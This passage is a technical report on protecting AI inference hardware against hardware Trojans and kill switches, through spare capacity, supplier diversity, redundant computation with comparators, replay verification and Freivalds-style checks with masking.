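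A slowdown caused by a Trojan is easy to mistake for one caused by network congestion or faulty hardware. According to *MCCL* (2026), slowdowns from congestion last 72 minutes on average, and those from faulty hardware can last much longer. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta finds slow GPUs by checking which ones keep the others waiting. This exposes one slow chip among many healthy ones, but not a Trojan that slows every chip equally. To detect that, an operator can time a fixed test job when the chips arrive and repeat it every week. The clock should be outside the server, because a malicious chip could misreport its own speed.

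### What ordinary failures already pay for

Accelerators often fail without any Trojan. In a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78 percent of them from hardware. For 100,000 GPUs, they report a failure every 18 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) estimates one every 30 minutes for a cluster of that size. A single failure can halt an entire training job, but in inference it normally takes out only the group of chips that runs one copy of the model.

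Operators already keep spare chips and use software to swap them in when others fail. IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent per month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). If a repair takes two weeks, 1 to 2.5 percent of the hardware is out of service at any time, so a fleet of 10,000 accelerators needs roughly 100 to 250 spares. *AIReSim* (2026) presents a simulator for working out such numbers in more detail.

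Diagnostic tools also help against Trojans. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, and their tool identified the right server in 97.8 percent of cases. Diagnostic tools and spare chips can handle a Trojan that disables a few chips a day, but not one that stops half the fleet, because operators choose the number of spares on the assumption that most chips fail independently.

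The normal failure rate also helps an operator recognize an attack. If 100,000 GPUs normally have one failure every 18 minutes, or about three per hour, then 30 in one hour almost certainly share a cause. That cause may still be innocent, like the firmware bug at Meta that put a growing number of storage drives into read-only mode. An attacker could disable chips slowly enough to stay within the normal range, but this gives the operator time to replace them.

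### How much capacity is enough

Suppose the service needs capacity L, and one supplier provides a share s of the total capacity C. If all of that supplier's chips stop, (1 − s)C remains. For the service to continue at full load, this must be at least L, so the operator needs:

C = L/(1 − s)

For a load that takes 10,000 accelerators of equal speed, this means:

| Supplier's share | Total capacity | Accelerators | Spare accelerators |
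|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5L | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| One half | 2L | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 80% | 5L | 50,000 | 40,000 |

Ordinary spares cover only a small part of this. The share s should be the largest supplier's, and the rule covers the loss of only one supplier. If two of three equal suppliers fail together, s is two thirds and the operator needs 3L.

The 80 percent row shows how wasteful it would be to keep that share, and is not a recommended purchase. Of the 50,000 accelerators, 40,000 come from the main supplier, although the other 10,000 could carry the whole load. Changing the shares is much cheaper. An operator with 10,000 accelerators from the main supplier and 2,500 from others, which is also an 80 percent share, can buy another 7,500 from the others. That brings the total to 20,000, and either half can then run the service.

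Counting brands can give a misleading value for s. If an operator buys half its chips from NVIDIA and half from AMD, s is one half for a Trojan inserted at NVIDIA. But if the foundry that makes both companies' chips inserts a Trojan in both designs, s is 1, and no amount of capacity will keep the service available.

Slowdowns require less spare capacity than complete failures. If a Trojan slows one supplier's chips by a fraction d, the rule becomes C = L/(1 − sd). When half the fleet loses 20 percent of its speed, a total capacity of 1.11L is enough.

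Chips from a second supplier may also help with checking results, but engineers have to adapt the software to them, and *SIGMA* (2025) reports frequent disruptions on newly introduced accelerator platforms. An operator probably shouldn't count on the full advertised capacity of new chips until they have run the real workload for some time.

The cheapest reserve is often a smaller model. The arithmetic per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights used, so a model with a fifth of the weights needs about a fifth of the capacity. Suppose normal service needs L accelerators, and a supplier that provides a share s of the operator's accelerators fails. To keep a fraction f of normal capacity, the operator needs fL/(1 − s) accelerators in total. If the supplier provides 80 percent of them and the fallback model is a fifth of the size, the total is L, so the operator needs no extra accelerators.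 However, the smaller model will give worse answers and may be unable to do some tasks.

The operator should rehearse this fallback by switching off one supplier's chips, first at a quiet hour and later under full load. The smaller model has to be stored in advance in a form the remaining chips can run, and someone on duty must have the authority to switch to it. A rehearsal may reveal that a supposedly independent service, such as the login system, was running on the chips that were switched off.

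### Keeping chips from stopping together

Spare accelerators are of little use if they stop too. A Trojan that counts running time stops chips in the order the operator switched them on. If an operator starts 12,000 accelerators in monthly groups of 1,000, the first group stops a month before the second. But the chips wait an average of five and a half months before doing any work, which is expensive for hardware that ages so quickly. It is cheaper to start most of the fleet over a few weeks and keep a reserve switched off.

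When a spare chip is switched off, a Trojan's counter does not advance and the chip does not wear out, so a switched-off reserve also helps against the aging Trojan by Heidary and Joardar. However, it takes longer to bring into service. Meta keeps some standby GPUs ready because restarting a job without them can mean waiting up to five minutes for replacements. An operator can keep a small reserve running for ordinary failures and a larger one switched off for an attack.

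Staggering doesn't help if the Trojan can read the calendar date. Accelerators usually get the date from the host, which gets it from a time server. An operator can withhold the real date from the accelerators and let a separate machine add it to the logs. A Trojan might still find the date in the model's input, since many services include it in their instructions to the model. Setting the clocks of a few servers three months ahead can provide an early warning, because a Trojan that relies on those clocks would stop these servers first. Regularly cutting the power clears a counter held in ordinary memory, but not one in permanent memory.

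The operator should block every incoming connection that the service doesn't need and switch off unused management interfaces, so that a stop signal is less likely to reach the chips. Physical isolation can also keep out radio signals. A signal hidden in a prompt is harder to block because the service has to accept prompts. Assigning each user to one part of the fleet limits how many chips a single malicious prompt can reach, although an attacker with many accounts can get around this.

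An attacker can also use automatic updates to deliver a signal or malicious firmware. A person should approve each update, install it on a small group of servers first, and never update two suppliers' chips at the same time. This delays fixes for ordinary security flaws, so urgent fixes may need a faster process.

### The allegation about NVIDIA's H20

The best-known dispute over availability concerns a kill switch, a mechanism for disabling a chip remotely. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market under US export limits. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking and to unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that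 NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature, but it gave no technical evidence.

According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Pan Helin, an adviser to China's industry ministry, argued in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) that summoning a company over security concerns follows international practice. China also has a reasonable point, since it can't fully inspect the chips and US politicians were openly asking for controls.

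NVIDIA denied the allegation the same evening. On August 5, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a kill switch creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He compared it to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. Reber accepted optional software that the user controls, such as a function for finding a lost phone, but not a permanent switch in the hardware.

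This is a good argument against building a kill switch, but it doesn't prove that none exists. NVIDIA can vouch for its official design, but perhaps not for what a rogue employee or its foundry might add. Neither the allegation nor the denial gives a buyer much reason to change the estimate of s.

### Disclosed controls

A control that the vendor announces is not a hardware Trojan, but it may still be able to stop the service.

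| Control | Disclosed | Can it stop the chip? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote shutdown in the H20 | No, if it exists | Yes | China alleges it, NVIDIA denies it |
| Location verification | Yes | Not by itself | One option in a bill before Congress |
| NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence | Yes | No, according to NVIDIA | NVIDIA is making it mandatory for some customers |
| Offline licensing | Yes | Yes, without a valid license | Research proposal |

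Location verification is meant to reveal smuggled chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted "landmark server" at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with its signed identity. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the signal covered at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. A late reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, since a busy network can also cause the delay.

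*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes offline licensing, in which chips perform operations only if they hold a cryptographic license. Governments could use this to enforce safety rules, and the paper suggests that it might build confidence in international agreements. For the operator, a refused renewal has the same effect as a Trojan set to disable the chip on a fixed date. If one authority licenses the whole fleet, s is again 1, and anyone who steals the authority's signing key may be able to interfere with every chip.

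NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool collects data on the location and condition of GPUs. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that customers install it themselves, that its code is open and that it can't disable a GPU. The tool was optional at first, but on November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require it for cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out accelerators. The tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. The requirement makes it less like the optional software that Reber defended, though it is still far from a kill switch.

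### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop advanced chips from reaching China. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, which Congress still had to pass, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The same package would restrict chip sales to China directly. In November, the Commerce Department also issued a rule to limit Chinese companies' remote use of large clusters abroad.

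*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in the House in June, is the most detailed version available, though the final text may differ. It gives the Commerce Department one year to require verification that exported AI chips have not gone to forbidden destinations. Exporters could use on-site audits, regular confirmations from a reliable company, or location verification by software. Chips in the United States are exempt.

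Supporters argue this is a modest measure against large-scale smuggling. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out that location software can't disable a chip or read what it computes, and claims that the act explicitly forbids kill switches. But Huizenga's text says only that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, which doesn't stop a vendor from adding one.

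Opponents doubt that the controls are safe or feasible. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that tracking mechanisms could create new vulnerabilities, and notes that an earlier version of the bill ordered a study of further controls, including kill switches. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, says NVIDIA representatives privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not confirm his account.

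For an operator outside the United States who wants to block incoming signals, the tracking method matters more than the tracking itself, because a chip that answers a landmark server needs an outside connection. An auditor can visit the site and check the chips without one.

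## Protecting integrity by running the same work on several chips

A Trojan can keep an accelerator running but make it give wrong answers. Spare chips do not help against this, so one protection is to send the same request to more than one chip and compare the results. Aircraft makers have long used this principle, for example in the Boeing 777's flight computers, but mainly against accidental failures, which tend to affect one computer at a time. An attacker, however, can make several chips fail at once in the same way.

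### Two chips or three

With duplication, two chips do the same work, and a trusted component called the comparator releases an answer only if both results match. A mismatch reveals a problem but not which chip caused it, so the comparator must hold back the answer. With triplication, the comparator accepts any result that at least two of the three chips agree on, so the service continues when one chip disagrees.

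Compared with duplication, a vote of three makes it harder for compromised chips to block answers but slightly easier for them to get a wrong answer accepted. If each chip again has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that compromised chips can block answers falls from 1.99 percent with duplication to 0.03 percent with voting, while the chance that they can get a wrong answer accepted rises from 0.01 to 0.03 percent.

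An operator can also run the work on two chips and use a third only if their results differ. This protects as well as a three-chip vote and takes little more computation than running two chips, but answers that need the third chip take longer.

The component that distributes the request to the chips must be trusted. If one accelerator's host forwarded the prompt to the others, a Trojan there could alter it, and all the chips would then agree on an answer to the altered prompt. For optical links, Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes passive splitters, which copy a signal through fused glass fibers and contain no logic. The servers should have no direct connection to one another, so that one compromised chip can't pass a trigger to the rest.

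The comparator belongs outside all of these servers, at their only exit. If it ran on the host of one of the accelerators, a Trojan in that accelerator might be able to overwrite its result through direct memory access. Comparing the outputs takes little computation, because in the earlier example of 1,000 users, the three chips together produce only about 5 million bits of tokens per second.

After a mismatch, the operator has to find the cause, which could be a Trojan, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Repeating the request on the same chip can help narrow it down. If the error recurs, the chip may have a permanent defect or a Trojan triggered by that input. If it doesn't, the cause may be a random error, but a Trojan triggered by a counter would look the same. The operator should keep a record of each chip's mismatches and take the chip out of service if they repeat. An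 attacker can also design a Trojan to cause mismatches and disrupt the service, so the operator needs spare capacity.

### A design for tiles that may contain Trojans

In *Resilient and Secure Programmable System-on-Chip Accelerator Offload*, Gouveia, Sheikh and colleagues (2024) tested voting on an FPGA. Their design, Samsara, divides the reconfigurable part of the chip into tiles. Each tile holds an accelerator or a processor, either of which may contain a Trojan added at the design stage.

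A trusted controller numbers each request, places it in memory that the tiles can read but not change, and starts a timer. It forwards a result once a majority of the tiles agree. If one of three tiles disagrees or responds too late, the controller reloads that tile after forwarding the majority result, if possible with a different design that does the same job. If there is no majority, it reloads all the tiles.

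Using three tiles instead of one added 1,054 clock cycles per request, or 10.54 microseconds at 100 megahertz (the paper's "milliseconds" is an error). Judging by the paper's comparison with an older protocol, a complete round took roughly 10,200 cycles, so the increase was about 12 percent. The test measured only the exchange of messages, and the percentage would be smaller with real work. Predicted power rose from 3.62 to 5.06 watts. The two extra tiles accounted for only about 0.15 watts of the increase, and most of the rest came from the circuitry for reloading tiles.

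Triplication would add much more overhead in an AI server than in Samsara, whose tiles were small general-purpose processors on a board where other parts used most of the power. Accelerators account for most of an AI server's cost and power use, so tripling them nearly triples both. An operator also can't load a new design into a GPU and has to replace it.

Samsara is secure only if a majority of its tiles are never compromised at once, so Gouveia and colleagues recommend using different designs across tiles. But they measured only speed, area and power, and used the same type of processor in every tile, so they did not test whether different designs fail independently. Cankaya describes a similar gap in SAFER PATH, an older proposal that relies on physically different processors but whose prototype had 30 identical cores on one FPGA.

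### When every chip has the same Trojan

Duplication and voting both fail under common-mode compromise, in which all the chips share the same Trojan. Suppose three GPUs of the same model contain a Trojan that a certain phrase triggers. When an input contains that phrase, the distributor sends it to all three GPUs, which change the answer in the same way. The comparator then releases the altered answer because the results match.

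Running the same work on identical chips protects against a device that someone swapped in a warehouse. It can also expose a Trojan that activates after a set running time, provided the operator switched the chips on at different times, because one chip will start giving wrong answers before the others.

Using different chips helps against the split backdoor by Amgain and colleagues, because only a chip with their Trojan gives the wrong answer, but it doesn't help if the backdoor is entirely in the model, since every chip then computes the same wrong answer from the same weights.

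Two brands of accelerator have less in common than two identical chips, but they are not fully independent:

| | An NVIDIA GPU and an AMD GPU |
|---|---|
| Core design | Different teams and source code |
| Licensed blocks | Possibly some of the same suppliers (neither company publishes a full list) |
| Design tools | Largely the same few toolmakers |
| Foundry | TSMC makes the main chips of both |
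| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM |
| Inference software | Often the same open-source programs |

A shared foundry is probably a smaller problem for integrity than for availability. An insider at TSMC could stop both brands with two Trojans, one to halt each chip. To get wrong output past the comparator, the two Trojans would have to produce the same wrong tokens for the same request, even though the chips' layouts have little in common. This is harder, but a state could attempt it.

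An operator who wants more independence between chips can check some of an NVIDIA GPU's answers on an Intel server processor made in Intel's own factories. The processor has a different core design and comes from a different foundry, but it is far too slow to check every answer, and its memory probably comes from one of the same three companies that supply memory for the GPU.

Separately written versions of a program can't be assumed to fail independently, as John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in a classic experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a missile-defense program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and even the worst failed in less than 1 percent of cases. But in 1,255 cases at least two versions failed together, about ten times as many cases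 as independent failures would have produced, and in two of those cases eight versions failed.

Those failures were honest mistakes, often in the same difficult parts of the problem, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how often chips would fail together. But an attacker would try to make failures coincide, and even a small chance that the attacker succeeds outweighs the benefit of extra chips. With a 0.1 percent chance of a Trojan common to all chips, the chance that a wrong answer wins a three-chip vote rises from 0.03 to about 0.13 percent. Using five chips would only lower it to about 0.10 percent.

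### Why honest chips disagree

A comparator must also allow for properly working chips that produce different texts. Computers round after each calculation, so the order of addition can change the sum. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. From left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

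Accelerators split long sums into pieces and add the pieces in parallel, and the way they split them depends partly on the circuits. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that the basic unit in NVIDIA's A100 adds eight products at a time to a running total, and that other generations use different arrangements. Chips also approximate functions such as exponentials in different ways.

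Even a single chip can give different answers to the same prompt, usually because the batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together, has changed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a different batch size changes how the software splits up the sums. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the chip's arithmetic is not random, since a GPU returns exactly the same bits when it repeats a matrix multiplication on the same data.

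The differences are usually tiny. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured them in models that convert text into lists of numbers. Changing the batch size altered the results by about 10⁻⁷ with 32-bit numbers and 10⁻⁴ with 16-bit numbers. In one 8-bit format, whose scale depends on the other inputs in the batch, the difference reached 0.03.

A tiny difference in scores is enough to change a word. Suppose one chip gives "rose" a score of 7.3412 and "grew" a score of 7.3411, and another chip gets the reverse. The first outputs "Prices rose" and the second "Prices grew." Each chip then uses its own word as input for the next one, so the texts can become completely different, although both may be correct.

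If two chips choose the same token 99 percent of the time when given the same preceding text, only 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent, of their 500-token answers would match completely. An exact comparison would therefore reject most answers of ordinary length even when both chips are free of Trojans.

### Making the results identical

One remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels, which are GPU routines that add numbers in the same order at every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers with the standard software but one with its own kernels, according to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's forum. Cankaya puts the loss of throughput at about 20 percent, but notes that DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the kernels in its V4 model. With these kernels, a comparator can require exactly equal outputs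 from chips of the same model, but those chips are also the most likely to share a Trojan.

Exact agreement between different chips is harder. The usual standard for computer arithmetic specifies how to round a sum or product, but not an exponential. A system called Verde controls the order of operations in software and uses 32-bit numbers. Cankaya reports that Verde produces identical results on several NVIDIA GPUs, but this does not yet show that it works across vendors. Using 32-bit numbers also gives up much of the speed that accelerators get from shorter ones.

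A third approach uses an ordinary processor to calculate exactly what a properly working GPU would have produced. Cankaya wrote an emulator that reproduces every rounding step of four NVIDIA GPU models. In tests on part of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, all 71 million intermediate values matched those of the real GPU. The operator has to record the GPU model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model was split among chips, and the batch size at each step.

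The emulator is a promising way to find Trojans because it lets a processor from another maker check a GPU's work without any tolerance for rounding. However, it copies some functions from real GPUs. For one function, Cankaya recorded a table of the GPU's outputs for every possible 32-bit input, so wrong outputs caused by a Trojan could end up in the emulator. An operator can check such a table against the exact mathematical values, and the two should differ only in the last digits.

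Emulation is also slow. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 requests a day for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take at least 30 server processors. The emulator doesn't yet cover other vendors' chips or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most of the largest models.

### Replaying an answer on another chip

Replay lets one chip check another's answer even if their arithmetic differs slightly. The first chip generates the answer, and the second receives the prompt and the finished answer. At each position, the second chip calculates which token it would have chosen after the prompt and the first chip's preceding tokens. The two texts can't diverge, so a harmless difference at one position doesn't affect the rest of the comparison.

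The checking chip can process all positions in one pass because it doesn't have to wait for each token before starting on the next. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) puts the throughput of checking at 3 to 10 times that of generation. It proposes separate verification servers, which the operator can design for security rather than speed.

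Replay saves less when the prompt is long, because both chips have to read it. Cankaya cites a usage study in which the average request had about 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 answer tokens. If a chip reads five tokens in the time it takes to generate one, the generating chip needs 5,400/5 + 600 = 1,680 units of time and the checking chip needs 6,000/5 = 1,200, or 71 percent as much. With a 100-token prompt and the same answer length, the checking chip would need only 23 percent as much time as the generating chip.

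A malicious checking chip could approve every answer by reporting each token as its own top prediction, since its input contains the answer it is supposed to check. An operator can test for this by mixing in altered answers and seeing whether the chip flags them. This test wouldn't expose a Trojan that approves wrong answers only when a trigger is present, so the checking chip should come from a different supplier than the chip it checks.

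### Comparison with a shared random seed

Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so a Trojan could swap in almost any plausible word and the change would look like chance. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this freedom with a method called Token-DiFR, in which both chips use the same seed, a starting number that determines the random numbers that follow.

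The checking chip calculates a score ℓᵢ for each possible token i. Multiplying the random number gᵢ by the temperature T, a setting that controls how varied the text is, and adding the result to the score gives:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

The token with the highest total is the one the model should choose. If t̂ is that token and t* is the one the generating chip actually chose, the difference is:

δ = z(t̂) − z(t*)

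Suppose the totals are 7.44 for "rose," 7.43 for "grew" and 1.60 for "fell." If the generating chip chose "rose," δ is zero. If it chose "grew," δ is 0.01, which could easily come from rounding. If it chose "fell," δ is 5.84, which is very unlikely to come from rounding.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on NVIDIA's A100 and H200 GPUs. In most of the honest setups, about 98 percent of tokens or more matched exactly. The researchers then changed the setup in several ways and averaged δ over batches of tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model with the noisiest results, they measured how well this average separated altered batches from honest ones:

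| Tokens in batch | Wrong seed | Weights rounded to 4 bits | KV cache rounded to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 100 | over 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

Each figure is the probability that an altered batch scores higher than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Token-DiFR is good at finding lasting changes that affect many tokens. The temperature change remained hard to detect with this average unless the two chips had matching hardware and software.

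None of these changes was a Trojan, and a Trojan may alter only one important word. Its effect would disappear in an average over thousands of tokens, so the comparator should also check the largest single difference. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, only one token in 100,000 had a δ above about 4.3. With a limit of 4.3, about one honest 500-token answer in 200 would cause a false alarm, and the operator could run it again on a third chip. These figures exclude the 0.04 percent of honest tokens that the checking chip's settings ruled out completely, which need a separate rule. For Qwen3-30B-A3B run on an A100 and checked on an H200, the equivalent limit would be about 9.1, which would let much larger changes through.

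Whatever the limit, a Trojan can still switch between words to which the model assigns nearly equal probability. This could change a narrowly favored "yes" to a "no", or hide a little stolen data in the choice of words.

Karvonen and colleagues ran their main tests only on NVIDIA chips, but they also checked five public services that run Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness and the need for a seed. Results from Groq, which designs its own chips, came close to the NVIDIA reference, so comparison across vendors seems feasible. Results from Cerebras, which also makes its own chips, differed more, but it used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the gap. Comparing vendors requires identical settings as well as a suitable limit.

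### Checking only a sample

An operator can save money by checking only some answers. If the comparator picks each answer with a probability of 1 percent, and each check recognizes a wrong answer, the chance of catching at least one of k corrupted answers is 1 − 0.99^k:

| Corrupted answers | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% |

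Sampling works well against a Trojan that corrupts many answers. As with teardowns, about 3,000 checks are enough if one answer in a thousand is wrong, whether the service produces a million answers a day or a billion. The comparator has to choose the sample at random after the answers are complete, so that the Trojan can't corrupt only the answers that won't be checked.

A Trojan meant for one target may corrupt a single answer, such as a payment instruction or a command from an AI agent. Checking a random 1 percent of answers would miss it 99 percent of the time, and a check after release might come too late. The operator therefore needs to check every such answer before releasing it. This delays the response, although the comparator can check long answers in blocks of, say, 50 tokens and release each block once it passes. A sensible compromise is to check everything that leads directly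 to an action and sample ordinary conversation. If a second full computation would take too much computing power, algebraic checks on a trusted processor may need less.

### Catching ordinary errors

The same comparisons catch silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, it traced six of 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days to this cause. In 2025, its engineers estimated that about one device in a thousand has such a fault.

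Identical chips work well for finding these faults because manufacturing defects usually differ from one chip to the next. Cankaya found that different A100 cards gave exactly the same results under the same conditions. If the software and batch size also match, even a tiny difference between the results of two such cards points to a fault.

Replay can also find software bugs. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug that prevented Anthropic's inference service from choosing the most likely tokens. It went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The researchers simulated a rarer fault by picking 1 percent of tokens at random from the model's top 2 or top 32 candidates. Token-DiFR detected both versions with Llama 3.1 8B.

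## Mathematical checks and masks applied by a trusted processor

Duplication and replay both need a second accelerator without the first one's Trojan. A trusted processor can instead check the results itself if checking them takes far less work than producing them. Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published such a check for it in 1977.

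### Freivalds' test

Suppose an accelerator has to multiply a weight matrix W by a matrix X, whose columns are the inputs for different tokens. It returns a matrix Y, which should equal WX. Beforehand, the trusted processor picks a secret vector r of random numbers, computes rᵀW and stores it. For each new X, it then tests whether:

(rᵀW)X = rᵀY

If Y is correct, both sides are the same product with the brackets in different places, so the test always passes. For example, let W have the rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and let the input be (5, 6). The correct result is (16, 39). With r = (3, 2), the stored product is (12, 11). The left side is 12 × 5 + 11 × 6 = 126, and the right side is 3 × 16 + 2 × 39 = 126. If a Trojan changes 39 to 40, the right side becomes 128 and the processor rejects the result. A Trojan with access to r could return the incorrect result (18, 36), which also gives 126, so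 r has to stay secret.

Suppose a column of Y has errors d₁, d₂ and so on, at least one of which is not zero. The test misses them only if r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + … = 0. For any fixed values of the other random numbers, at most one value of the random number multiplying a nonzero error makes this sum zero. If the processor draws each random number uniformly from a set S, a wrong result therefore passes with a probability of at most 1/|S|. With k independent secret vectors, the probability is at most 1/|S|ᵏ.

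For a square matrix of width 8,192, the accelerator performs 8,192², or about 67 million, multiplications per input. The check needs 16,384 multiplications (8,192 for each side of the equation), which is 1/4,096 as many.

The bound holds for any Trojan and any trigger, even if every accelerator has the same Trojan. But an accelerator with direct memory access might replace a result after it has passed the check. In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), the trusted module guards against this by freezing a copy of the operands and the claimed result before it draws the random vectors, and using only that copy afterward.

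The test leaves out three things:

- **Nonlinear steps:** The test doesn't cover functions such as ReLU, so the trusted processor has to compute them itself.
- **Attention:** In this part of a language model, which relates each token to the earlier ones, both matrices depend on the conversation. The processor can't prepare rᵀW in advance.
- **Rounding:** The two sides must match exactly, and ordinary floating-point results would differ in the last digits even on an honest chip. The accelerator therefore has to calculate with whole numbers.

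### Slalom

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) turned the test into a complete system for image-recognition networks. An untrusted GPU computes the linear layers, and an SGX enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor, checks the results and does the rest of the computation. In VGG-16, the rest was about 1.5 percent of the total. Slalom multiplies weights and inputs by 256 and rounds them, so 0.7312 becomes 187. It then calculates modulo the prime p = 2²⁴ − 3, keeping only the remainder after division by p. These steps lowered accuracy by less than half a percent.

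With one secret vector, the chance that a wrong result passes a check is at most about one in 17 million. Tramèr and Boneh note that reusing the vector for n checks raises this bound at most n-fold, so a busy service needs more than one vector. With three vectors, the chance that any wrong result passes in a trillion checks is at most about one in five billion.

Slalom can also hide the input from the GPU by adding a mask, a vector m of random numbers:

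1. The enclave picks m and computes Wm ahead of time.
2. When an input x arrives, the enclave sends x + m to the GPU.
3. The GPU returns W(x + m), which equals Wx + Wm.
4. The enclave subtracts Wm, tests the result and applies the nonlinear function.
5. The next layer starts with a new mask.

Because the calculation is modulo p, every masked number is equally likely to have any value, and the GPU learns nothing about x.

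Slalom raised throughput 6 to 20 times with checks alone, and 4 to 11 times with checks and masks, compared with running the whole network in the enclave. An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave, so Slalom ran at less than half the GPU's speed. These speedups are mainly of historical interest because the enclaves of 2018 had only 128 megabytes of protected memory.

The figures for masks also exclude preparation. Each mask can be used only once, and computing Wm takes as much work as the multiplication it protects. The enclave can do this when demand is low, but a busy service has few such periods.

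Slalom protects the integrity of the computation and the privacy of the inputs, but it does not hide the weights, because the GPU needs W in readable form to multiply by it. It also requires trusting the Intel processor. A buyer who distrusts Intel could use a separate, simpler chip for the trusted part, as Tramèr and Boneh also mention.

### How masks block a trigger

Masks can also prevent an attacker from activating a Trojan through the input. In 2011 Adam Waksman and Simha Sethumadhavan of Columbia University proposed scrambling data before it enters an untrusted circuit and unscrambling the result, so that a trigger value never arrives in the form that activates the Trojan. They also proposed reordering data to break up triggers that consist of a sequence, and cutting the power regularly to reset counters that could activate a Trojan.

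Even if an attacker types exactly the right prompt into a neural network, the chip receives it with random numbers added. A 64-bit trigger then matches with a probability of 1 in 2⁶⁴ per attempt, so the attacker does no better than a tester who feeds in random numbers. These masks would also disable the split backdoor by Amgain and colleagues, whose Trojan waits for unusually high values in certain neurons, because they would hide those values from the chip.

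Masking the data does not hide every trigger. The chip can still count clock cycles and measure its temperature, the number of tokens in a prompt, and the time between requests. The weights are also unmasked, so the Trojan by Warnecke and colleagues could still identify its target model and replace 30 weights. Freivalds' test would detect the replacement, provided the trusted processor computed rᵀW from a genuine copy of the weights.

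### Language models

A Slalom-style division of work is slow for language models because of attention. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* that the table of attention scores grows with the square of the prompt's length. For 6,000 tokens, each of the many parallel units in a layer has a table with 36 million entries. The GPU has to send all of these entries to the trusted processor, and often waits while that processor applies softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions, and returns the results.

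Chen and colleagues instead let the GPU compute all of attention, including softmax, while a protected area of an Intel processor only verifies it. On models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this design produced the first token after a 6,000-token prompt 2.6 to 3.4 times faster than the Slalom-style division did, and it generated each token of a 10,000-token answer 3.9 to 5.4 times faster. But it was only 2.2 to 3.2 times as fast as running the whole model on the trusted processor, so for long answers the Slalom-style division must have been slower than using no GPU at all. The new design protects only integrity.

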